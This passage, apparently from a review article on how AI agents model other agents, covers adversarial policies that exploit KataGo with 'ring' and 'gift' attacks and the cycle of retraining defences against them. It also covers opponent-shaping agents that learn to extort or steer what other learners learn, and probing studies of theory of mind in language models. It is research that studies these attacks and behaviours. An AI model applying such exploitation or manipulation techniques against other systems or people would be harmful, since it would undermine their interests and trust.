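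Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on KGS, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that lead would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several programs, including ELF OpenGo and the Chinese program FineArt.

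Understanding may not explain the gap between Pelrine's 93 percent win rate and the adversary's 6.1 percent against Leela Zero. Pelrine's 15 games were against a version of KataGo, which the adversary also beat nearly every time. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often. Pelrine is also much better than the adversary at ordinary Go, which matters because the attacker has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

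### What the human's understanding added

Understanding the attack gave Pelrine a short plan: get the program to surround a small group, surround the resulting ring, and make the capture certain before the program defends. The plan doesn't depend on KataGo's exact replies, so it can still work after an unexpected move or against a different opponent. Pelrine also didn't need access to the program's network or a million practice games.

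The last step of the plan also relies on the program misjudging the board. The ring is in danger but the program rates it as safe, and the attacker has to finish before that rating changes. If a Go program's estimates count as beliefs, this is close to the fourth grade of agent modeling, in which one agent attributes beliefs to another.

A later attack shows this kind of reasoning more clearly. Tseng and colleagues had trained an adversary that beat a better-defended KataGo using a ring of a very particular shape, and Pelrine tried to copy the attack. More than 20 attempts failed against KataGo at 512 visits. In the attempt that succeeded, the last threat to the ring was also a natural move for another purpose. Pelrine's team thinks this made KataGo less likely to examine the move's effect on the ring. The adversary didn't seem to use this trick.

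In other cases the adversary's detailed access helped more than a human's understanding. One of Tseng and colleagues' attacks works only if the victim searches a certain part of the board enough to choose a bad move there, but not enough to discover that it is bad. Pelrine could carry out this attack against KataGo without search but failed at 256 and 512 visits. The adversary won 91 percent of its games at 512 visits, probably because it could keep the victim's search within that range much more precisely than Pelrine could.

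### Training KataGo against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions containing rings, with the positions hand-picked by Wu. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9 percent of games when the new network played without search, and none of 400 when the network searched. Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary, using about half as much computing as its original training. The retrained adversary won 47 percent of games against the network at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but now built the ring at the side of the board instead of in a corner.

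Tseng and colleagues continued this contest and tested two other defenses. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries beat each defended program.

| Defended program | Victim's visits per move | Attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% |
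| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 4,096 | Ring | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | Ring | 42% |
| Transformer-based program | 65,536 | Ring | 78% |

In a new attack, called the "gift," KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones in a place where KataGo then needs to capture one back. But Go has a rule against repeating an earlier board position, and the adversary has arranged the board so that this rule forbids the recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo trained with this rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, calls the gift inexplicable.

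In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and the newest ring attack to its training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91 percent to zero, and the ring adversary's from 65 to 3 percent. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary that won 75 percent of its games. It builds a larger, longer ring.

For the nine-round defense, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. After each round, KataGo could usually beat every earlier adversary if it searched a little. The next adversary could usually beat it again, though some could do so only when KataGo searched very little. A human would use the same simple defense against the rings in all nine rounds. A KataGo developer, commenting under *Beyond the Board*, a post about these results, advised against putting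 much weight on which variant a particular adversary finds.

KataGo apparently learned to handle particular rings, much as the adversaries had learned to beat particular networks. Each side trained against a frozen opponent, and what it learned often helped little once the opponent changed.

The defenses did make attacks harder. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the victims. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary against the final victim, using less than 5 percent of the computing used to train that victim. This adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.

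### Why a different kind of network didn't solve the problem

KataGo's network is convolutional, so most of its layers combine information from neighboring points on the board. That fits Wu's account of how it miscounts the liberties of a ring. A transformer can connect distant points directly, so one might expect it to do better.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program by self-play until it played about as well as top professionals. As the table shows, a retrained adversary beat it 78 percent of the time. In one test position on a small board, Black was winning, but the program gave White an 80 percent chance of winning because of a ring of stones. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2 percent.

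Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself may never have to learn about rings. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, give a reason to doubt that self-play is the whole explanation. They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. On positions from 24 of the ring adversary's games, the measured chance of a successful attack was 70 percent for a purely convolutional network and 24 percent for one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers.

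Given the 70 percent figure, learning from human games doesn't seem to prevent the mistake either. Rings are rare in ordinary human play as well as in self-play, so a shortage of examples could explain both results. The mixed network does better on these positions, but they came from a fixed attack, and KataGo's defenses also worked well against fixed attacks until someone retrained the adversary.

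### Where Go programs stand now

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They didn't test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still describes KataGo as a state-of-the-art program that adversarial policies can exploit, but it relies on earlier papers for that claim.

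It is therefore unclear whether the newest networks would withstand a newly trained adversary. The May 2024 network had trained on ring positions for well over a year, yet Tseng and colleagues adapted an existing adversary to beat it using less than 1 percent of the compute used to train it. Every victim in these experiments was frozen, so it could not learn from its losses. They suggest trying a defense that updates the victim while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

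## Game agents that came to track what others see, do and learn

The adversaries in the robot and Go experiments each trained against one frozen opponent at a time, so they could rely on habits that worked against that opponent. An agent has more reason to keep track of others if they differ from one game to the next or change during a game.

### Food that a rival may be watching

When two chimpanzees can reach the same food, the dominant one almost always gets it. In one series of experiments, researchers placed food between two chimpanzees so that the dominant animal couldn't see one of the pieces. The subordinate got more food in this condition, so it seemed to take account of what the dominant one could see.

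In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), Labash, Aru and colleagues turned this into a game on a small grid. The learning agent plays the subordinate. It gains 1,000 points for eating the food out of the dominant's sight, loses 1,000 for eating it in view, and loses 0.1 for every step. The dominant doesn't move or learn, and it sees the half of the board in front of it. The dominant's position and direction vary, and so does the food's position, which gives more than 20,000 starting layouts.

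The researchers trained four versions of the agent. The best one saw the board from its own position and moved relative to the direction it was facing. It fetched the food in 93 percent of the layouts where that was safe and left it alone in 99 percent of the layouts where it wasn't safe. The other three used a fixed, map-like view, compass directions for movement, or both. They did worse, and the least successful fetched safe food only 33 percent of the time.

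Labash and colleagues then used linear probes on the activations to predict whether the dominant could see the food. This worked reliably for three of the four versions, although only one of them played well. At least two versions therefore contained the information but still played badly, apparently because they had trouble turning it into the right movements. The researchers didn't alter the activations, so they couldn't tell whether even the best version's choices depended on the information.

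Representing what another agent can see belongs to the third grade of agent modeling. The subordinate partly qualifies, since it can treat food that it sees as hidden from the dominant. But because the dominant faces one of four directions and sees half the board, the subordinate only has to compare the food's row or column with the dominant's. An agent that lost points for eating food in a floodlight's beam could learn the same rule.

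A better test would hide the food behind a wall, as in some of the chimpanzee experiments, and see whether the agent could cope without retraining. Labash and colleagues call their result only "level 0" perspective taking because the agent practiced one task for thousands of episodes, whereas chimpanzees and children pass such tests without training.

### What it is worth to track another agent

Suppose the dominant agent can see the food half the time. An agent that can't tell when will average zero points per game whether it always eats or never does. One that can tell will eat only when it is safe and average 500 points, ignoring the small penalty for moving.

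More generally, let the other agent be in condition k with probability p_k, and let R(a, k) be the expected reward for action a in that condition. Knowing the condition before acting is worth

$$G = \sum_k p_k \max_a R(a,k) \;-\; \max_a \sum_k p_k R(a,k).$$

The first term is the average reward for choosing the best action in each condition, and the second is the reward for the best single action. G is zero if the condition never varies or if the same action is always best, even when the reward differs a lot between conditions. For example, a strong opponent may halve an agent's winnings, but estimating the opponent's strength helps the agent only if it should play differently against a weak one.

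An exception is that many reinforcement learning programs also train a network to estimate future reward. That estimate improves with information about anything that affects the reward, even if the information doesn't change the best action. Training can therefore push such a program to track more about other agents than it needs to choose its actions.

*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that a network can learn to distinguish opponents without being trained on labels for them. The network was trained to capture information about an agent's own future rewards, using only what the agent observed and its previous action. A linear probe on the trained network could identify which opponent the agent was facing in simplified poker, a chase and a food-gathering game. The same probe did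 worse on an untrained network in all three games, and close to chance in poker, so nearly all the information in poker came from training.

The researchers also compared several opponent-modeling methods against more and less diverse sets of opponents. The differences between methods generally grew as the opponents became more diverse, as one would expect if a good model of the opponent helps more when opponents require different responses.

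### A neuron for the teammate with the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied a richer game, a version of the video game *Quake III Arena* in which two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Players can send opponents back to base by tagging them. The DeepMind researchers trained 30 agents together on randomly generated maps, drawing teammates and opponents from the same group. Each agent received the image on its screen and the game's points. Its reward was a weighted combination of those points, and an evolutionary process adjusted the weights to favor winning.

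On average, a pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game than a pair of people with experience of such games. The researchers tested whether a simple classifier could read 200 yes-or-no facts from an agent's activations, such as whether it had seen its teammate recently. They found a single neuron that was active only when the teammate was holding the flag. After about 45,000 games, information about whether the teammate had the flag was spread over many neurons, and by around 200,000 games that single neuron represented it.

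This information would help an agent decide what to do, because it should usually go for the opposing team's flag if nobody on its team has it, and do something else if its teammate does. Midway through training, the agents often followed a teammate carrying the flag, though they later mostly stopped.

Still, the neuron may be weaker evidence that the agent models its teammate than it seems. The game shows the status of the flags on the screen. In a team of two, if the team has the opponents' flag and the agent isn't carrying it, the teammate must be, so the agent might not have to watch its teammate. The neuron also represents only whether the teammate has the flag now, not what the teammate will do or can see.

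Researchers could test whether the agent relies on the neuron by switching it off while the teammate has the flag and seeing whether the agent goes looking for the flag itself. There is little research on the internals of such agents, and Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called it "anecdotal" and urged the field to adopt methods such as activation patching.

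### Following an expert who then leaves

One can also test whether an agent uses information about another by changing what the other does. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by another DeepMind team, describes an agent that must visit colored spheres in a hidden order, over and over. It gains a point for each correct sphere and loses one for each mistake. With n spheres, the chance of guessing a correct order is

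$$\frac{2}{(n-1)!}$$

or 1 in 3 for four spheres, 1 in 12 for five and 1 in 60 for six. An expert who knows the order is present for part of the game. The trained agent follows the expert and keeps to the order after the expert has left. It can do this with human experts on unfamiliar maps, although its training used no human data.

The formula contains a 2 because the agent can visit the spheres in either direction for the same reward. The team used this to test whether the agent copies the expert. An agent that just performed better in company would have no reason to prefer the expert's direction, but this one consistently chose it. Information about the expert's route must therefore be somewhere in the agent's network and affect what the agent does.

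The team also reports finding neurons that encode social information. The network was also trained to predict where the nearest other player was, so these neurons aren't a product of reward alone. The team lists this prediction task among the ingredients needed for the behavior to emerge.

The expert in this game doesn't affect the agent's reward, but watching it helps because its route reveals the order, which does affect the reward. The team also proves that a simpler learner, which sees the complete state of the game and stores a separate value for every state, can't learn to copy an expert that has no effect on the reward, because the state already contains everything the expert could reveal. So tracking another agent can help even if that agent doesn't affect the outcome, as long as it reveals something useful that the learner can't see for itself.

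### When a built-in opponent model helps

Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, tested these conditions in a game where two players compete for seven pieces of food on a grid and fog hides everything beyond a short distance. The agent's opponent model, a separate network, predicts which piece the opponent is heading for and passes the prediction to the network that chooses the agent's moves. After training, the researchers blanked out the prediction to see how much the agent depended on it.

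The table shows how many more pieces of food this agent collected per game than a similar agent that never had an opponent model. Two equally good players would average 3.5 pieces each.

| Opponent | Fog | With predictions | Predictions blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar food-seeker | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Familiar food-seeker | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Unfamiliar food-seeker | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
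| Unfamiliar food-seeker | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Opponent that shadows the agent | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Opponent that shadows the agent | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

Blanking the predictions removed the whole advantage in five of the six cases. Against the familiar opponent, it reduced the agent's food by 1.10 pieces in thick fog and 0.48 in thin fog, so the agent relied on the predictions more when it could see less. Some of this loss may have occurred because the agent had never encountered a blank input in training. Each setting had only three training runs, so the smaller differences in the table don't mean much.

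The predictions hardly helped against the last opponent, which races to whatever food is nearest the agent. Its destination depends on where the agent is, and the agent already knows that. They also added little on a second map where the food was close together, at least when training went well, because an agent that lost one piece could quickly reach another. (In settings where ordinary training was unstable, having the opponent model made it more reliable, and much of that benefit survived blanking.)

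Which predictions are useful also depends on the game. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues gave their agent four kinds of prediction and let it learn how much weight to give each. In poker, the agent relied most on predictions of what the opponent could see and of future states of the game. In two of the other three games, it relied most on predictions of its own future reward.

Petran and Edelkamp also found that when they trained both networks from scratch together, the early predictions were little better than noise. The network choosing the moves learned to ignore them and rarely started using them again, so the researchers had to train the opponent model first. This matters for implicit models because an opponent model that is very useful once finished can still fail to develop from reward if a half-formed one doesn't help enough.

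### An adversary that told two robots apart

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, a method for generating training tasks automatically. It trains two agents, called the protagonist and the antagonist, and an adversary that sets tasks for both. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. The antagonist is also trained to widen this gap, while the protagonist is trained to narrow it. This encourages the adversary to find tasks that are possible but that the protagonist hasn't mastered.

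In one set of experiments, the adversary built mazes by placing the agent, the goal and then the obstacles, one at a time. It finished each maze before either agent entered, so it couldn't treat the two differently. The researchers also tried PAIRED on a simulated robot, with an adversary that could change the resistance of the robot's joints as the robot moved. Dharna and colleagues report that this failed. The adversary seemed to distinguish the two agents, and it applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist while making the antagonist's task easier.

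In an invented example, if the adversary applies the same force to both, the antagonist might score 60 and the protagonist 50, a gap of 10. The adversary could gain by widening the gap to 80 if it applied less force to the antagonist and more to the protagonist, so that they scored 90 and 10.

The researchers never fully worked out how the adversary told the agents apart. The two may have started to move differently, so that the adversary could tell from the robot's current state which agent was controlling it. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states that the adversary could recognize.

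If this explanation is right, the adversary may not have had a variable for the agent's identity. It could have learned to push hard in some states and gently in others, which would affect the two agents differently without representing that there were two. Researchers could check by starting the protagonist in a state typical of the antagonist. If the adversary kept pushing gently, it would be responding to the state. If it soon pushed hard again, it would probably be tracking which agent it faced.

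### Influencing what another agent learns

None of the agents so far had to consider that its own behavior might change what another agent learns. This matters in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. In a single round, a player always does better by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ordinary reinforcement learners that train together often end up defecting.

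*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods for dealing with this into two families. One includes LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. A LOLA agent explicitly models how its opponent will update its behavior and uses calculus to work out how the agent's own behavior will affect that update.

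Suppose a favor costs the giver 1 point and is worth 3 to the receiver. Ben does Anna a favor with probability y, and she returns it with probability x. Their expected payoffs are

$$V_A = y(3 - x), \qquad V_B = y(3x - 1).$$

Let x and y both be 0.5. An ordinary learner in Anna's place looks at how V_A changes with x while y stays fixed. The slope is −0.5, so she learns to return fewer favors. But Ben is learning too. If his learning rate is 0.1, his next y will be y′ = y + 0.1(3x − 1) = 0.55, which depends on x. LOLA takes this into account:

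$$\frac{d}{dx}\big[y'(3-x)\big] = 0.3(3-x) - y' = 0.75 - 0.55 = 0.20.$$

The slope is now positive, so Anna learns to return more favors because this will teach Ben to do more of them.

LOLA's model of the opponent is quite detailed, but its designers built it in. According to Weis and colleagues, such methods also need rigid assumptions about how the opponent learns, and these assumptions become inconsistent if the opponent also accounts for the agent's learning.

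The other family includes M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), which Christopher Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022. It treats a long stretch of play, during which the opponent updates many times, as a single game, and rewards the agent for its total score over that stretch. The agent can then discover by trial and error which behavior leads the opponent to learn something useful to the agent, without an explicit model of the opponent's updates. This works only if the opponent updates often and the agent updates slowly.

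Weis and colleagues describe earlier work in which the best strategy against a simple learner is extortion. With the usual payoffs, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. An extorter can mix its moves so that, on average, its gain above 1 point is three times the opponent's. An opponent that always cooperates then averages about 1.9 points per round, and the extorter about 3.7. This is unfair, but the opponent still gets more than the 1 point it would get from mutual defection, so a learner that follows its own reward will learn to cooperate.

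### Adapting to an opponent during a game

Weis and colleagues show that agents can acquire such behavior without the special machinery of either family. Their agents played games of 100 rounds, half against another learning agent and half against a simple opponent drawn at random from a large pool. Each simple opponent had five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out which opponent they were facing from the moves alone.

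Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. They learned to defect if the researchers either removed the pool of simple opponents or told the agents at the start who the opponent was. In both cases, the agents no longer had to infer anything about the opponent during the game.

The researchers explain the result in stages. They first trained an agent only against the pool. It learned to find the best response to each opponent within a single game, while the numbers in its network stayed fixed. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. The first agent's ability to adapt made it exploitable, because the new agent could steer what it adapted to. Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other toward cooperating, first within games and then, as training continued, from one game to the next.

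An agent that responds differently to different opponents must have something in its memory that distinguishes them, as with the blocker facing two runners. That would be a type variable, the second grade of agent modeling. The evidence for it here comes from behavior, not probes. Weis and colleagues' main method also trains each agent to predict the other player's moves, so the agents don't learn from reward alone. But they got the same cooperation with a standard reinforcement learning method that treats other players as part of the environment.

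The frozen agent in the second stage adapts during a game, but it follows a fixed rule, so its next move depends only on the history of that game. If the state includes that history, an extorter can treat the frozen agent as part of the environment, just as the robot adversary could treat the runner. In principle, an agent could therefore learn to manipulate another's learning without representing that the other is learning. The extorter in this experiment probably represented more about the other agent than this requires, because its training included predicting that agent's moves.

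### A network trained to model agents

All of these agents learned about others while being trained to get a reward. ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind*, was instead trained to watch an agent move around a grid and predict what it would do next. One part of the network summarizes the agent's behavior in earlier episodes, another summarizes the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to make the prediction. ToMnet sees the whole grid and takes no actions of its own.

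In one experiment, ToMnet observed three kinds of agents trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet learned to tell the three kinds apart without labels. It also split the sighted agents without memory into two groups, which surprised the researchers. They then found that one group explored by following the wall on its left and the other by following the wall on its right.

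Another experiment adapted a classic test of whether children understand false beliefs, similar to the earlier example of the roommate and the moved cookies. In the grid version, an agent sees its target object but must first go somewhere else. When it gets there, the objects sometimes swap places. If the swap happens out of the agent's sight, the agent still heads for the target's old location. ToMnet sees the swap but correctly predicts that the agent will go to the wrong place. It does this even when trained without any swaps.

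This is close to the fourth grade, which requires a system to attribute beliefs that differ from the facts. But a simpler rule could explain much of it. ToMnet may have learned that an agent's next move depends little on anything far away from it, which gives the right answer without representing what the agent believes. Its predictions fit this fairly well, since the effect of a change didn't drop sharply at the edge of the agent's view, and changes the agent couldn't see still had some effect. The researchers also trained a version to state where the agent thought each object was, but they used belief reports from the agents themselves to train it.

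Even if the simpler explanation is right, ToMnet learned more about other agents than Labash and colleagues' subordinate did. ToMnet's score depended on anything that affected what an agent would do, while the subordinate's reward depended on a single fact about the dominant. Rabinowitz and colleagues think a system can learn that others act on mistaken beliefs just by observing competent agents that can't see everything. They don't credit their network's design, which they call very straightforward.

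## Language models and the beliefs of the people they read about

Developers first train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. People wrote nearly all of that text, and much of it is about other people. If someone in a novel moves a character's letter while she is out of the room, the next sentence may well have her look for it in the drawer where she left it. A model that keeps track of where she thinks the letter is will predict that sentence better than one that keeps track only of where it actually is.

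Tracking a writer's beliefs also helps a model predict text, just as tracking a player's skill helps it predict chess moves. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives the example of a text that offers the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model needs some ability to predict what else such a writer would believe.

After pretraining, developers usually train a chatbot further, on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. An ability that appears only after this post-training isn't evidence of what training on prediction alone produces.

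### The false-belief test

John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. Where will John look for the cat when he comes home?

As in the roommate example, the answer is the basket, where the cat was before Mark moved it. If John had watched Mark move it, the answer would be the box, and a system could get that right by knowing where the cat is, without considering John. But a system that always names the old location would pass the false-belief version, in which John doesn't see the move. A good test therefore gives credit only for getting both versions right.

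Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave language models stories about characters with false beliefs and at first reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-old children. He later made the test stricter in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), using 40 tasks, each with a false-belief story, three controls in which the character knows the truth, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to answer 16 prompts correctly to solve one task. If each prompt had two equally likely answers, guessing would succeed about once in 65,000 tries. GPT-3.5 solved 20 percent of the tasks. In the published version (2024), GPT-4 solved 75 percent, which matched six-year-olds.

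Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded to Kosinski's first report by changing details of the stories. In one story, Mark moves a cat from one container to another while John is away. When Ullman made the containers transparent, so that John could see the cat as soon as he walked in, GPT-3.5 still gave a 94 percent probability that John would think it was in the old place. The probability was 97 percent when Mark phoned John to tell him about the move and John believed him. When Ullman asked where Mark thought the cat was, GPT-3.5 gave 99 percent to the old place, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

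Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score. A machine that correctly multiplies 5 by 5 and 3 by 7 but fails on 213 by 261 probably hasn't learned to multiply.

That argument assumes that people would pass the altered tests, but Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) found in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* that they don't always. People and models both got nearly everything right on ordinary false-belief stories. The GPT models did badly on the altered ones, as Ullman had found, but 757 people also failed half of the alterations. Some of these mistakes may have more to do with overlooking physical details, such as that one can see through glass, than with beliefs.

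Strachan and colleagues also tested whether models recognize a faux pas, such as a visitor calling some curtains horrible without knowing that her friend has just bought them. When asked whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't give enough information. When asked whether it was more likely that she knew or that she didn't, GPT-4 was right every time. It could evidently make the inference but usually didn't give a definite answer unless asked what was likely, perhaps because of measures developers use to make chatbots cautious. Llama 2, an openly available model, scored higher than people on the original question, but apparently only because it tended to answer that characters didn't know things.

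### Harder stories and newer models

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, urged researchers to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, as psychologists do when they test animals. One way is to generate stories with unfamiliar plots, which Melanie Sclar and colleagues did in 2025 by varying who enters, leaves, talks and moves things. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, report that on stories selected to be difficult for models, GPT-4o was right 9 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B never was.

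Those two models normally answer without much reasoning first. Today's leading models can work through a problem in writing before answering, which should help them keep track of who enters and leaves in a long story. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) gave such models Strachan and colleagues' tests and some newly altered stories, and concluded that reasoning makes performance more robust. The failures from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. But a model that reasons in writing may succeed by listing who saw what, so its score doesn't show whether pretraining gave it an internal model of beliefs.

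### What prediction alone produced

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested copies of models that developers had saved at different points in training. In one test story, David stores some wine in the garage. While he is out, Marta moves it to the fridge. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word after "David thinks the wine is in the", or after a similar sentence in which David looks for the wine.

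Pythia models of every size performed at chance on false-belief stories. The Olmo 2 models had trained on roughly ten times as much text. The two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), rose above chance late in pretraining, but only when the story's last sentence contained "thinks". When that sentence instead described a character looking for an object, they did worse than chance because they favored the object's real location. Post-training greatly improved the 13-billion-parameter model on the sentences about looking.

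So prediction alone had produced some sensitivity to beliefs, but part of it was sensitivity to the word "thinks". The word also pushed the largest model toward the old location when David had watched the move, and even when Marta had moved the wine herself, the same mistake that GPT-3.5 made about Mark. A model could reasonably learn this from text, since writers often use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or wrong.

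The model also tracked events inconsistently. It learned to answer where the wine started and ended up before it learned to answer the belief question, as one would expect. But when asked who had first put the wine away, it tended to name Marta instead of David. David's belief depends on what he did and saw, so a model with a coherent representation of the story should have answered correctly.

Post-training doesn't always help. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested several models with and without it on stories like the one about the cat. In Qwen2.5-7B, post-training cut accuracy on the false-belief versions from 42.5 to 10.5 percent. In Llama-3-8B, it raised accuracy on those versions from 48 to 68 percent, but when the character was present for the move, accuracy fell from 23.5 to 19 percent. A model can therefore score higher on false-belief stories because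 it names the old location more often, without any better grasp of who knows what.

### Separating a character's belief from the truth

Probes that can read a character's belief separately from the facts would be evidence for the fourth grade of agent modeling. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for this evidence in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model.

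In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contained and recorded the output of every attention head at the end of the text. For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it. Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 percent accurate.

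To test whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues trained another probe to distinguish all four combinations of truth and belief. The probe gave them a direction in each head's activations for "the character believes this, but it is false". They pushed the activations of the most informative heads in that direction while the model answered questions about other stories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, including how often a model got both versions of a story right. The random pushes are a control.

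| Model | Intervention | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B | Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | Belief direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Belief direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The last column matters most. Mistral got much better at telling the two versions apart. DeepSeek hardly improved, so the push mostly made it more likely to choose the outdated answer, whether or not the character had seen the change.

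Even Mistral's improvement may come partly from weakening the model's own record of the facts, which a test for the fourth grade should leave unchanged. Pushing only away from "this is true" raised the model's false-belief score from 33 to 49 percent, while pushing only toward "the character believes this" didn't help.

### How a model looks up what a character knows

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out a mechanism in much more detail. They studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct and checked their findings in two other models. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to answer what Carla believes the cup contains.

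The model answers by a process that resembles finding a book in a library, where a catalog number leads to the shelf.

1. As it reads the story, the model gives each character, object and drink an internal label for its order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla is the second.

2. It copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the place in the text where "coffee" appears, next to the label for "second drink". This ties the character, the object and the drink together.

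3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the end of the text. Attention heads there look back for a place with matching labels and retrieve "second drink".

4. The model uses "second drink" to look back once more and fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. They tested the last step by activation patching. They wrote another story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the right answer is "tea". They then copied activations from the end of that text into the model's run on the original story.

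When the researchers copied activations from after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because it had already retrieved the word by then. When they copied activations from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. These activations must have encoded "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, since random damage would be very unlikely to produce that wrong answer so consistently.

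So far, the model has only tracked who did what. If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the right answer is "unknown", unless the story includes a sentence stating that Bob can see what Carla does. The model gives that sentence its own label, and a third lookback uses the label to bring information about Carla into the answer about Bob. Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a story where one character could see the other into a story where he couldn't, and the answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. The retrieved information seems to be Carla's order label, though stories with only two characters aren't enough to be sure.

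The researchers analyzed only stories for which the models answered correctly, and these stories state outright who can see whom. So the mechanism may not explain how a model works out who noticed what in a messier story. However, the researchers also found signs of the same mechanism in the stories that Zhu and colleagues used.

### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

Like a belief, a photograph can be out of date. If someone photographs a food truck on Elm Avenue and the truck then moves to Juniper Lane, the photo still shows it on Elm Avenue. Psychologists use such stories as controls because they have the same structure as false-belief stories but don't require thinking about minds. In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds substantially more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs.

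Sahin and colleagues made the same comparison in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the models that Prakash and colleagues studied, and repeated part of it in Google's Gemma-2-27B. They added a third kind of problem, in the programming language Python. After `b = a.copy()`, changing the list `a` leaves `b` with the old values, but after `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too.

The researchers patched each of Qwen's 1,920 attention heads with its output on a matched prompt. Some pairs of prompts differed in whether the belief was out of date, and others in which answer was correct. Two largely separate groups of heads handled these differences. Heads in layers 29 to 35 responded to whether the belief was out of date, and heads in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the answer. When both changed at once, the sum of the two effects predicted the combined effect almost perfectly (r =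 0.98).

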